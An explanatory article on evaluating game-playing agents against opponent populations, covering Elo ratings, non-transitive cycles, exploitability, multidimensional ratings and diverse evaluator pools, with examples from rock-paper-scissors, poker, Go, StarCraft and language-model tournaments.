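# Rating players against diverse opponent populations: interaction graphs, game-theoretic ratings and measures of strategic diversity

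## What does it mean to measure a player against a population?

Population-based evaluation estimates how strong a player is from its results against a set of other players, called a population or opponent pool. The player may be a person, a chess engine, a poker program or any other system that chooses moves in a game. Testers need a population because a player gets a score only by playing others, whereas a runner can be timed alone. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick Your Battles*, a DeepMind study of how to train varied game-playing programs, that performance in such games exists only relative to other players, and that a result against one opponent can be a misleading guide to results against another.

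Odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, shows how a player's measured performance can depend on its opponents. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how a bot running the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero played humans at blitz speed, starting each game without a rook. The bot's performance rating rose with the rating of its opponents, and reached 2417, the level of an International Master, against the nine titled players. The Leela team attributes this to the bot's search, which assumes an opponent good enough to score 50% at these odds. As a result, the bot often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and give the bot a chance to win.

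Strength in ordinary chess does not fully carry over to odds chess either. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), an odds engine improves as it examines more positions per move, but only up to a point. After that, it starts to play like the strongest engines in normal chess, which are weaker at odds. A modified search that keeps expecting imperfect replies from the opponent raised the Elo rating of the Leela odds bots against humans online by another 150 points.

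### A game small enough to write down

The nine entries in the rock-paper-scissors payoff table show most of the difficulty of measuring a player against a population. Each entry gives the result for the player named on the left, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
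| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This is a payoff table, which lists the average result of every player against every other. A game with more than two seats needs a table with more than two dimensions. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, and the plain strategies in a single round of rock-paper-scissors are rock, paper and scissors. A mixed strategy chooses among several strategies with fixed probabilities, for example rock half the time and paper half the time. Its payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by those probabilities.

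Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss, which need not be true in a general-sum game. The survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the example of two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both go to Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they go to different concerts, both get 0.

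Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. This loop is called a cycle, and a game that has one is non-transitive. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) draw rock-paper-scissors as a ring of three points, with an arrow leading to the winner of each pair. Cycles also occur in games of skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in more than one billion human games from the servers Lichess and FICS, and found that players tended to get stuck at the ratings where cycles were most common.

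A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, paper is the best response to rock. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing alone. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. If a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These amounts add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the player can win on average by choosing that throw. The opponent would then do better by copying the player and tying, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, all three amounts must therefore be zero, which means r = p = s = 1/3.

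Exploitability measures how far a player is from this safe position. It is how much more a best-responding opponent can win from the player than from an unexploitable one. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture has an exploitability of 0. A player who throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses 1/4 per round to an opponent who always throws paper. A player who always throws rock loses every round to that opponent and has an exploitability of 1, the largest possible. In poker, one player acts before the other, so *StratFormer* (2026), a study of programs that adapt to their opponents, averages a player's exploitability over the two seats.

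### Whole programs as strategies

Nobody can write out a strategy for chess or StarCraft move by move. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Chaturanga*, Kiekintveld, Wellman and Singh faced this problem with a four-player ancestor of chess, and defined a strategy as any process that selects a move for each possible board position, however it works. Their method is to choose a set of candidate strategies, play them against one another to fill in a payoff table, and analyse the table as if it were the game, which is then called an empirical game.

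The name "empirical game-theoretic analysis" goes back to Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006), but Wellman and colleagues trace the practice to work from 2000 to 2002. That work includes William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, in which he simulated bidding strategies in a supply chain and looked for approximate equilibria among them. Wellman and colleagues' survey includes an example in which three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of those already won. Each distinct combination of fractions is simulated ten thousand times to estimate the average payoffs. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. No bidder gains by switching alone, so the combination is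 an equilibrium. Finding it this way requires a simulator and a list of strategies, but no auction theory.

The same step turns StarCraft II, a real-time war game, into a table. DeepMind's program AlphaStar grew out of a league of agents that trained against each other. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) treats each of 888 agents from the final league as one strategy. The resulting table has 888 rows and 888 columns, which cover 393,828 distinct pairings, and it has the same form as the nine-cell table above. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses "agent" and "strategy" as synonyms for this reason. It also warns that testers rarely know the exact table. They estimate its cells from a sample of games, so any ranking they compute from it is uncertain too.

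Sampling error is only one way the table differs from the game. Wellman and colleagues add that the simulator may be an approximation, and that the table covers only a small part of the strategies the rules allow. This limited coverage matters most for StarCraft. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analyses the table for AlphaStar's league and finds mostly plain dominance, with a significant cyclic part. That pattern arises partly because later agents trained to beat earlier ones, which never had a chance to prepare for their successors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) observes that the early agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, and cautions that the table describes the geometry of the league, which may differ from that of StarCraft II itself.

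### Learners, trainers and evaluators

Garnelo and colleagues distinguish three roles, each of which can be filled by one player or a whole population. Their example is an agent that will compete in an online gaming league. The learner is the agent itself, whose parameters change during training. Trainers are the opponents it gains experience against, which may be older agents or human players. Evaluators are the opponents used to measure the learner, in this case all the other players in the league.

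In practice the roles of trainer and evaluator overlap. Learners often serve as each other's trainers, and developers often test an agent on the opponents that trained it, which can give misleading results. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose only trainer always throws rock will end up throwing paper. It scores +1 if the same trainer then evaluates it, but −1 if the evaluator throws scissors. Kiekintveld and colleagues saw a version of this problem in chaturanga, and warn that the position-scoring function a program learns may depend heavily on which agents were in the training pool. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the trainer's difficulty this way: "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear."

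### The average result and the worst result

An evaluator population can measure a player's average result against a stated field, with each opponent weighted by how often the player will meet it, or the player's worst result against any opponent. Garnelo and colleagues propose the worst result as a measure of absolute performance and write it as f(v) = min φ(v, w), where φ(v, w) is the payoff of player v against opponent w and the minimum is over every possible w.

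A player who always throws rock averages +1 against a field of scissors players, but its worst-case score is −1, because an opponent could always throw paper. In a mixed field, its average is the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players, so a tester can get any average from −1 to +1 by choosing the field. A player who throws rock, paper and scissors with equal probability averages 0 against every field, so its worst-case score is also 0. It therefore ranks below the rock player on average score when scissors players outnumber paper players, but above it on worst-case score.

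Which quantity to prefer depends on what the tester knows about future opponents. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game protects against all of them, as *StratFormer* notes, while a best response earns the most from one opponent and may lose badly if the guess about that opponent was wrong. The price is easy to compute in rock-paper-scissors. Take a player who throws paper outright with probability x and otherwise plays the even mixture. Against always-rock this player earns x per round, and an opponent who switches to scissors can win exactly x back. Every gain from exploiting a weak opponent comes with an equal exposure. (In general-sum games the protection lapses: both concerts are equilibria for the music lovers, and a person who heads for Bach alone gets nothing.)

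A tie with an unexploitable opponent shows very little about a player. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which presents a poker program of that name, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an equilibrium player only ties with a player who almost always throws rock. The paper reports a similar result in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Act1 and Slumbot, two of the top programs in an annual computer competition, were statistically level when they played each other, within 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Yet Act1 was less exploitable by about 1,300 thousandths, and a professional regards 50 as a good margin. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent and a baseline that both came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc hold'em, a six-card toy version of the game, although the agent earned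 more than the baseline from each of a set of scripted weak opponents. The gains were largest against reckless bettors and close to nothing against cautious ones, who leave little to win.

A player's average result is easy to measure, but finding its worst case requires a search over all possible opponents. In Leduc hold'em, a computer can do that search exactly. For larger games, testers build an opponent and measure how much it wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained separate agents solely to beat Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones, where 2 would mean winning every round by a successful bid. A better-trained attacker might have won more, so such figures are lower bounds on a player's worst-case loss.

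Moravčík and colleagues used a simpler attacker for no-limit hold'em, which has more than 10^160 decision points. The attacker uses the program's action probabilities to work out which cards the program may hold, then picks the best reply assuming no more betting follows. Act1 and Slumbot both lost far more to it than the 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand that a player loses by always folding. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by an estimated 486 thousandths over 44,852 hands, and it beat the attacker by more than 350. This is good evidence that DeepStack both beats strong human players and is hard to exploit, though a better attacker might still find a weakness.

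*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both quantities on one population of 43 bots, mostly entries and house players from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Matches last 1,000 rounds, so a strategy is now a program that can study the opponent's past throws and try to predict the next. A player's average is its mean score per match against a bot drawn at random, and its worst loss is the most it loses to any of the 43.

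| Player | Average score per match | Worst loss to any of the 43 bots |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1000.0 |
| Even mixture | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 |
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 |

The even mixture's 9.3 comes from sampling noise and predictable random-number generators; in theory it is 0. Greenberg, which won the second competition, exploits the field heavily and loses almost nothing to it. The worst-loss column is again only a lower bound on how much each player can lose. When the researchers trained new opponents against each bot, those opponents usually won more than any of the 43 bots had. On average, the worst loss found using the 43 bots was only about 75% of the loss found by training.

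Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither the average nor the worst loss suffices alone, and they rank players by subtracting the worst loss from the average. This puts Biopic ahead of Phasenbott, 160 to 121, although Phasenbott earns more on average. They acknowledge that weighting the two equally is a choice. Phasenbott would rank first if the worst loss had less than about half the weight of the average.

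## When can one number describe a player's strength?

The Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives every player one number. The chance that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their numbers, r_i and r_j:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula on a different scale in 1952, for ranking items by comparing them in pairs, so many papers call it the Bradley–Terry model.

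*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where language models play each other, rates eleven models at chess from 40 games per pair. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1325 and o3 is rated 1009. The 316-point gap gives Gemini an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−316/400)) = 0.86 per game, so it should score about 34 points out of 40 against o3, with a draw counting half. Only the gap affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. This tournament puts its weakest model at 0, while others centre the field on 1000 or 1200.

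The older way to calculate ratings is to adjust them after every game by K × (result − predicted result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 16, a favourite who leads by 200 points gains 3.8 points for a win and loses 12.2 for a defeat. The newer way is to fit all the ratings at once to the whole record of games. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a set of 22 social games for language models, uses the newer method because the order of the games then makes no difference, and because six games per pair would be too few for ratings updated after each game to settle.

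*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that the ratings settle when every player's predicted total score equals its actual total. The formula has to match only these totals, which many different payoff tables can share.

### The assumption behind the formula

In the Elo formula, a win rate of p corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points. A player who wins 75% of games against an opponent is 191 points ahead, and one who wins 90% is 382 ahead. The formula assumes that these gaps add up. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, then A must be 382 points ahead of C and beat C 90% of the time.

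Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for this. Elo ratings can reproduce the payoff table if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A add up to zero.

When the test holds, every mix of opponents leads to the same ratings, apart from sampling error, because each pairing implies the same position for a player on the scale. When it fails, a rating is a compromise between conflicting results, and the weight of each result depends on who played whom and how often.

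### Cycles

Rock, paper and scissors fail the test completely. Each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The formula then gives each side a 50% chance in every pairing, although the winner is certain. If each throw instead won 90% of the time against the one it normally beats, rock would have to be rated 382 points above scissors, scissors 382 above paper, and paper 382 above rock. Together these gaps would put rock 1,145 points above itself, which is impossible.

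The same thing happened among strong Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined published results for seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and for Zen, an older program, and focused on a cycle among three of these programs. One AlphaGo variant used a value network, which judges positions, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The last column of the table shows an extended rating, explained below.

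| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings favour the wrong player in two of the three pairings. They put the policy variant 63 points ahead of the value variant, but the actual result corresponds to a 147-point lead for the value variant.

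### Results with no cycle that still mislead

A single rating can fail to describe players' strength even when the players have a clear order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of three-player examples in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. There is no cycle, and player 1 is the best player head-to-head.

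Player 2 has the higher total score, however, with 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 against player 1's 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Fitting the ratings puts player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and gives player 2 a 61% chance in their match, which player 2 in fact wins 45% of the time. If player 3 drops out of the pool, player 1 leads by 35 points. Neither of the top two has changed, but the presence of a weak third player reverses their order. (Adding copies of player 3 would widen player 2's lead further.)

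Bertrand and colleagues find such reversals over a wide range of win rates, mostly where the top player wins narrowly and the second player beats the third by a large margin. A tester who only checks the payoff table for cycles will miss this kind of error, because the table has none.

### Ratings with more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced multidimensional Elo, which keeps the rating and adds a correction for cycles. It converts each win rate into a gap in points and rates each player by its average gap over the field. It then subtracts the differences between ratings from the table of gaps. What remains contains all the cyclic behaviour, and the method approximates this remainder with a few extra numbers per player.

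In the simplest version each player has a rating r and two extra numbers, a and b. The predicted gap between players i and j is

(r_i − r_j) + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j)

Two extra numbers per throw are enough to describe the 90% version of rock-paper-scissors. Let all three throws have a rating of 0, and let (a, b) be (21, 0) for rock, (−10.5, 18.2) for scissors and (−10.5, −18.2) for paper. For rock against scissors, the second bracket is 21 × 18.2 − 0 × (−10.5) = 382, which corresponds to a 90% win rate. Scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same value. Plotted as points (a, b), the three throws are evenly spaced on a circle.

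A game with more complex interactions between players needs more pairs of numbers, and plain Elo uses none. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) notes that the extended version, like Elo, learns by small corrections after each game.

On the eight Go programs, the simplest version cut the overall distance between the predicted and actual tables from 0.85 to 0.35 and predicted the right favourite in all three pairings above. The improvement is real, but part of it is expected because this version uses 24 numbers, three per program, to fit only 28 pairings.

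Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating. Their building block, the disc game, is the second bracket alone: a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j. It can express a ranking as well as a cycle. If every b is 1, it reduces to a_i − a_j, which is plain Elo. If every b is positive, it can be rewritten as

b_i × b_j × (a_i/b_i − a_j/b_j)

Here a/b acts as a player's strength and fixes who is the favourite, while b controls how strongly a difference in strength shows up in results. This repairs the three-player example. Strengths of 2,046, 1,023 and 0 with b values of 0.034, 1 and 0.5 reproduce all three win rates. Player 1 is the strongest, and its tiny b keeps its matches close to even. (Three players are an easy case, as one disc game can always fit them exactly.)

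Whether a disc game is a ranking or a cycle depends on where the origin lies relative to the players, each plotted as a point (a, b). If the origin lies inside a rubber band stretched around the points, as it does for rock, paper and scissors, one cycle runs through all the players. If it lies outside, there is no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that these are the only cases, except when the origin lies exactly on the band. They also prove that any payoff table of a two-player zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is a ranking. The largest disc game in the sum shows whether the game is mainly a ranking or mainly a cycle. On payoff tables from real games, including chess and StarCraft II, the method predicted results better than Elo.

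Both repairs are less convenient than a single rating. A player with two or more numbers has no single place in a list, and a disc game that forms a cycle gives no order at all. A win rate of 0 or 100% also corresponds to an infinite gap, so the fitting procedure must treat lopsided pairings, such as the policy variant against Zen, specially.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examines where in a game cycles occur, whereas earlier work had asked whether they exist. It sorts players into layers, starting with a payoff table of many players, such as search programs of different depths or the AlphaStar league. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the table, puts the players that the equilibrium plays with positive probability in the top layer, and repeats the process on the rest. The wider a layer is, and the more three-player cycles pass through its members,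 the more the game resembles rock-paper-scissors at that level of skill.

For games such as Tic-Tac-Toe, Go and StarCraft II, the layers are arranged like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everyone. Players between these extremes can combine good and bad habits in many ways, and each combination does well against some of the others and badly against the rest.

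The paper also shows that the cycles can be very long. Suppose programs identify themselves to each other through their opening moves, and then one program in each pair resigns according to a list agreed in advance. If each program has enough moves to send n binary signals, there can be 2^n such programs, and the list can arrange their results in any pattern, including a single cycle through all of them. These programs belong in the middle of the spinning top, because a program that resigns on cue cannot be near perfect. The argument proves that the rules allow such cycles, but it is little help in predicting which cycles a tester will meet, because nobody would build these programs for serious play.

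The shape affects how large a test population must be. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each have a novice and an expert version, every expert beats every novice, and the usual cycle holds within each level. Testing against novice rock alone cannot separate novice paper from the experts, because they all beat it. Only an expert beats all three novices. To show that a player has risen above a level, a tester needs opponents that cover that level, and the middle levels need the most opponents. The paper applies the same reasoning to training, where a learner that beats only part of a level may cycle through strategies without improving.

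Many classic examples from game theory textbooks lack this layered shape. Rock-paper-scissors, for instance, is a single layer with no top or bottom. The layering is also practical only for two-player zero-sum games because, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, computing a Nash equilibrium is considered intractable for other games.

### Three tournaments of 2026

Three studies from 2026 let a reader compare a single number with the detailed results behind it. The SocialGym and Game Arena studies tested language models, and *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested agents trained to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck.

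| | Ananda Kumar | He and colleagues | Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Exploding Kittens, two players | 18 competitive social games | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em |
| Players | 50 trained agents | 10 language models | 10 language models |
| Amount of play | 500 games per pair, then 2,000 per pair among the top 20 | About 3,700 comparisons per model | 20,000 hands per pair |
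| Single number | Bradley–Terry rating | Bradley–Terry rating | Average winnings per 100 hands |
| Check on it | Number of opponents beaten | Results against stronger, similar and weaker opponents | Share of matches won against each opponent |

In the card game, a single number described the agents' strength poorly. The highest-rated of the 50 agents lost to 11 of its 49 opponents and came eighth when Ananda Kumar ranked agents by how many opponents they beat. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The agent that beat the most opponents won between 49% and 70% of its games against each opponent. As in the three-player example of Bertrand and colleagues, one agent beats weak opponents by wide margins and another beats nearly everyone narrowly. Ranking by opponents beaten instead of games won moved 23 of the 50 agents two or more places.

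There were also cycles in 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pairing. Some of these cycles must be noise, since many of the pairings were close to even and the margin of error over 500 games is about four points. Noise does not explain all of them, because the lower-rated agent won by more than that margin in 26 of the 190 pairings, and chance would produce about five such results if every pairing were even.

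Noise in small samples can create apparent cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in the full set of 31,472 games of Werewolf, a hidden-role game, that eight language models played in Game Arena. When they drew samples of 1,000 games from the same data, they found about two cycles per sample on average.

Ananda Kumar also had the top 20 agents play two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. An agent's rank among the 20 did not predict how well it did against the language models. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was −0.12 when agents were ranked by opponents beaten and −0.28 when they were ranked by rating. The three agents that did best against the language models had finished 16th, 17th and 20th among the 20. With so few agents, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so the results suggest no relation rather than a reversed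 one. The 20 had also been selected by rating, which leaves little difference in strength to detect. All of them beat the language models easily, winning 82.5% to 92.8% of games, so the rating did distinguish strong from weak players on a coarse scale.

The SocialGym result seems to show the opposite. He et al. divided each model's opponents into those more than 30 points stronger, within 30 points, and more than 30 points weaker, then compared the actual win rate with the Elo prediction. The two agreed within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. When they recalculated each model's rating from only the top three, middle four or bottom three opponents, the rating changed by 8 points on average, which is small compared with the 200-point gap between the best and worst models.

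Part of this agreement follows from the method. The fit forces predicted and actual totals to match, so GPT-5-mini, whose opponents were all in the weaker group, was almost certain to match its prediction. The check also averages over opponents, which can hide cycles. Rock, paper and scissors would pass the first part of the check perfectly, because rock wins half its games against its two equally rated opponents, as predicted. The result therefore shows that a SocialGym rating does not depend much on whether the opponents are strong or weak, but it does not rule out cycles among models of similar strength.

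The rating also averages over games, which hides large differences in how models rank from game to game. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and last overall, came first in three of the 18 games. One was a smuggling game in which it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini, first overall, usually took the bribe. The ranking from the six games with hidden roles, which made up 43% of the play, had a correlation of 0.96 with the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.47 for four bluffing games and 0.04 for two economic games.

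The poker ranking used a single number, money won. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 came third with 27.1. But Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, while o3 won or drew eight. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that Grok 4's total came from large wins over a few opponents. One of those opponents was GPT-5 mini, which Grok 4 beat in 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, about two thirds of the six winning models' combined gains. Third place therefore depended heavily on who took the most from one very weak player. It was also uncertain because the 95% intervals for third and fourth place overlapped, running from 15 to 39 for Grok 4 and from 12 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

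### What separates the two kinds of game

A single number is enough to identify the right favourite whenever the gap between two players' ratings is larger than the effect of their particular matchup. In the Go example, the two AlphaGo variants were 63 rating points apart and the matchup effect was 210 points, so the ratings gave the wrong favourite. Against a program 600 points weaker, the same effect would have changed the margin but not the favourite.

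The most important difference between the games is therefore how far apart the players are. In the Game Arena chess tournament, ratings ran from 0 to 1325 and the top two models stood almost 300 points above the third, so matchup effects would have to be very large to change that order. Among the top 20 Exploding Kittens agents, the champion won only 54.5% of its games and the tenth-placed agent won 50.8%, so small differences in style decide the order. Even within one game, a single number can work for a field of mixed strength but fail for a field of close rivals, which is what most leaderboards have near the top. In the spinning-top model, cycles are most likely among rivals of middling skill, and these may include the best agents in a league if they are still middling by the standards of the game.

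Whether one number can describe a player's strength also depends on how varied the tasks are. A chess rating summarises one kind of contest, while the overall SocialGym rating combines contests that reward different habits. Rankings also differ between chess and poker, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first in chess but eighth of ten in poker.

A single number is safest when a player beats every opponent. GPT-5.2 had the highest winnings of the poker models and was the only one to beat every opponent, winning 57% to 76% of its matches against each. In the playoff among the top 20 Exploding Kittens agents, the champion won all 19 of its pairings and also had the highest rating. In both tournaments, the order below first place depended on the measure used. Ananda Kumar recommends publishing a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outside opponents, and stating which of these supports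 a headline claim.

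## Do varied opponents give a truer estimate of strength?

The worst-case score f(v) is a minimum over every possible opponent, and no test can include them all. Garnelo and colleagues replace it with the minimum over a finite evaluator population. The replacement is accurate for a player if the population contains an opponent that beats this player almost as heavily as a best response would. Otherwise, the test overestimates the player's worst-case score. They favor diverse populations because these may contain such an opponent for any player tested.

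Consider a player who throws rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Always paper | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |
| Always scissors | 60% | 20% | +0.4 |

The player's true worst-case score is −0.4, but its worst score against a pool without paper is 0. The even mixture also scores 0 against that pool, so the test gives an exploitable player the same score as an unexploitable one. Adding a hundred more opponents that mix rock and scissors in different proportions would not help, because the player scores between 0 and +0.4 against each of them. Adding one opponent that throws paper 80% of the time and rock and scissors 10% each would lower the estimate to −0.28.

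In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a pool of three opponents (always rock, always paper and always scissors) gives the exact worst case for every player, since no mixture can beat a player more heavily than the best single throw does. In larger games, a pool containing the best response to each player also gives the exact worst case, so ten players need at most ten opponents. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, a web page on work that De Jong and Pollack published in 2004, describes a result for a more demanding test, which compares candidates on each opponent separately instead of combining the results into one score. For any given set of candidates, a limited set of opponents can evaluate them exactly as well as all possible opponents. The test needs at most one opponent for each ordered pair of candidates, to show that the first can outdo the second, so ten candidates need at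 most 90 opponents. Finding these opponents is difficult, and a new candidate may require new ones.

A tester cannot tell from the results alone that an important opponent is missing. In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a pool with only rock and paper. Paper looks like the better player until scissors is added and completes the cycle. Any player that seems plainly inferior could likewise belong to a cycle whose other members are absent. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, nothing strong can be inferred about the whole game from a finite population.

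### Scoring one population against another

Testers often want to compare whole populations, such as the groups of agents that different training methods produce. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a score for this purpose, relative population performance, which Garnelo and colleagues write as

u(P, P′) = pᵀ A q

Here A is the payoff table, with the players of P as rows and the players of P′ as columns. An equilibrium of the table gives the probabilities p for choosing among the players of P and q for choosing among the players of P′. The formula multiplies each entry by the chance of that pairing and adds up the results. The total is P's average payoff per game when each side chooses among its own players as well as it can. A table can have several equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game they all give the same total.

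If P has only one player, the other side picks whichever opponent does best against it, and u is that player's worst result in the pool. Relative population performance therefore extends the worst-case score from players to populations, and it depends on the choice of pool in the same way. Suppose P contains rock and paper, and the pool contains rock and scissors. Both sides should choose rock two thirds of the time, and P wins 1/3 per game on average. If paper joins the pool, P does best by choosing paper two thirds of the time, but still loses 1/3 per game on average.

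In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed a score called population effectivity, which measures a population against the whole space of strategies instead of one pool. For the population of rock and paper the score is −1/3, which is easy to calculate because an opponent has only three possible throws. In a large game, calculating the score requires a search for the strongest opponent, and the difficulty of that search is why testers used pools.

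### Three games for the test

Garnelo and colleagues tested their argument on games small enough to analyse. Two are continuous versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the first, a strategy is a point on a plane with three bell-shaped hills, one each for rock, paper and scissors. The height of each hill at that point sets how much of that throw the strategy contains. A point near the top of the rock hill is a strong rock, while a point in the centre mixes all three equally. A strong rock also beats a weak rock, so the game has a scale of strength as well as a cycle. The second version has seven hills, each beating three others and losing to three. The hills lie closer together, and learners are more likely to chase one another in circles.

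The remaining game is Colonel Blotto. Two players each divide 100 tokens among seven areas at the same time. Whoever places more tokens in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to construct:

| Allocation | Tokens in the seven areas | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 15, 15 | Stacked |
| Concentrated | 25, 25, 25, 25, 0, 0, 0 | Even |
| Stacked | 97, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Concentrated |

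There are about 1.7 billion ways to divide the tokens, so nobody can fill in the complete payoff table.

### Ninety populations and three kinds of evaluator

For each game, Garnelo and colleagues trained populations of four agents under nine interaction graphs, which set the opponents that each agent learns from. They trained 15 populations per graph and kept the ten with the highest effective diversity, a measure of how much a population's equilibrium players beat one another, leaving 90 populations per game. They then computed each population's relative performance against two trained pools, one with high effective diversity and one with low. For the two continuous games, they also used a pool with all the equilibrium strategies, which they treated as the ground truth.

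Scores from the high-diversity pool matched the ground truth better than those from the low-diversity pool. The difference was larger with seven hills than with three, and Garnelo and colleagues infer that variety among evaluators seems to matter more as games become more complex.

The result supports the argument, but the evidence is thin. It consists of scatter plots of performance against diversity, with no correlation or average error to show how much better the diverse pool was. Keeping only the ten most diverse of fifteen runs removed many of the populations that had collapsed onto one strategy, so the plots do not show how well either pool would have scored them. Blotto has no ground truth, so comparing two pools cannot show which is closer to the right answer. The evidence for the claim about complexity therefore comes from two versions of one game.

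The test was also easy to pass, because the game has only three hills. A population has high effective diversity when its members are on different hills, and it then contains something close to a best response to every player. A low-diversity pool gathered on one hill has the same gap as the pool without paper. The experiment confirms that covering the cycle makes a pool better, but it cannot show what happens in a game where nobody knows which strategies matter.

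The StarCraft II experiments, the third setting in the study, could not settle this. The evaluators were agents that followed hard-coded strategies, and every trained population scored zero against them on relative performance, which means that the test set contained at least one opponent that no member of the population ever beat. A worst-case score like this is uninformative when one evaluator is too strong for every population. Garnelo and colleagues switched to the best agent's average win rate over the test set, which did separate the populations.

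### Forty-three bots with different habits

The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues uses a pool of 43 hand-written bots. Of these, 25 are competition entries, mostly by different programmers, and 18 are house bots, some of them deliberately weak. One house bot takes its throws from the digits of pi, and another throws whatever beats the opponent's previous throw. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next throw, has several ways of second-guessing each one, and plays whichever has worked best so far. Greenberg extends this design with more predictors.

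The bots are more alike than their origins suggest. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict throws in games among 30 randomly chosen bots, then tested it on games among the remaining bots. It predicted 69% of throws correctly for the training bots and 56% for the unseen bots, compared with 33% for random guessing. Many of the unseen bots must therefore have habits similar to the training bots', and the pool holds fewer than 43 distinct styles.

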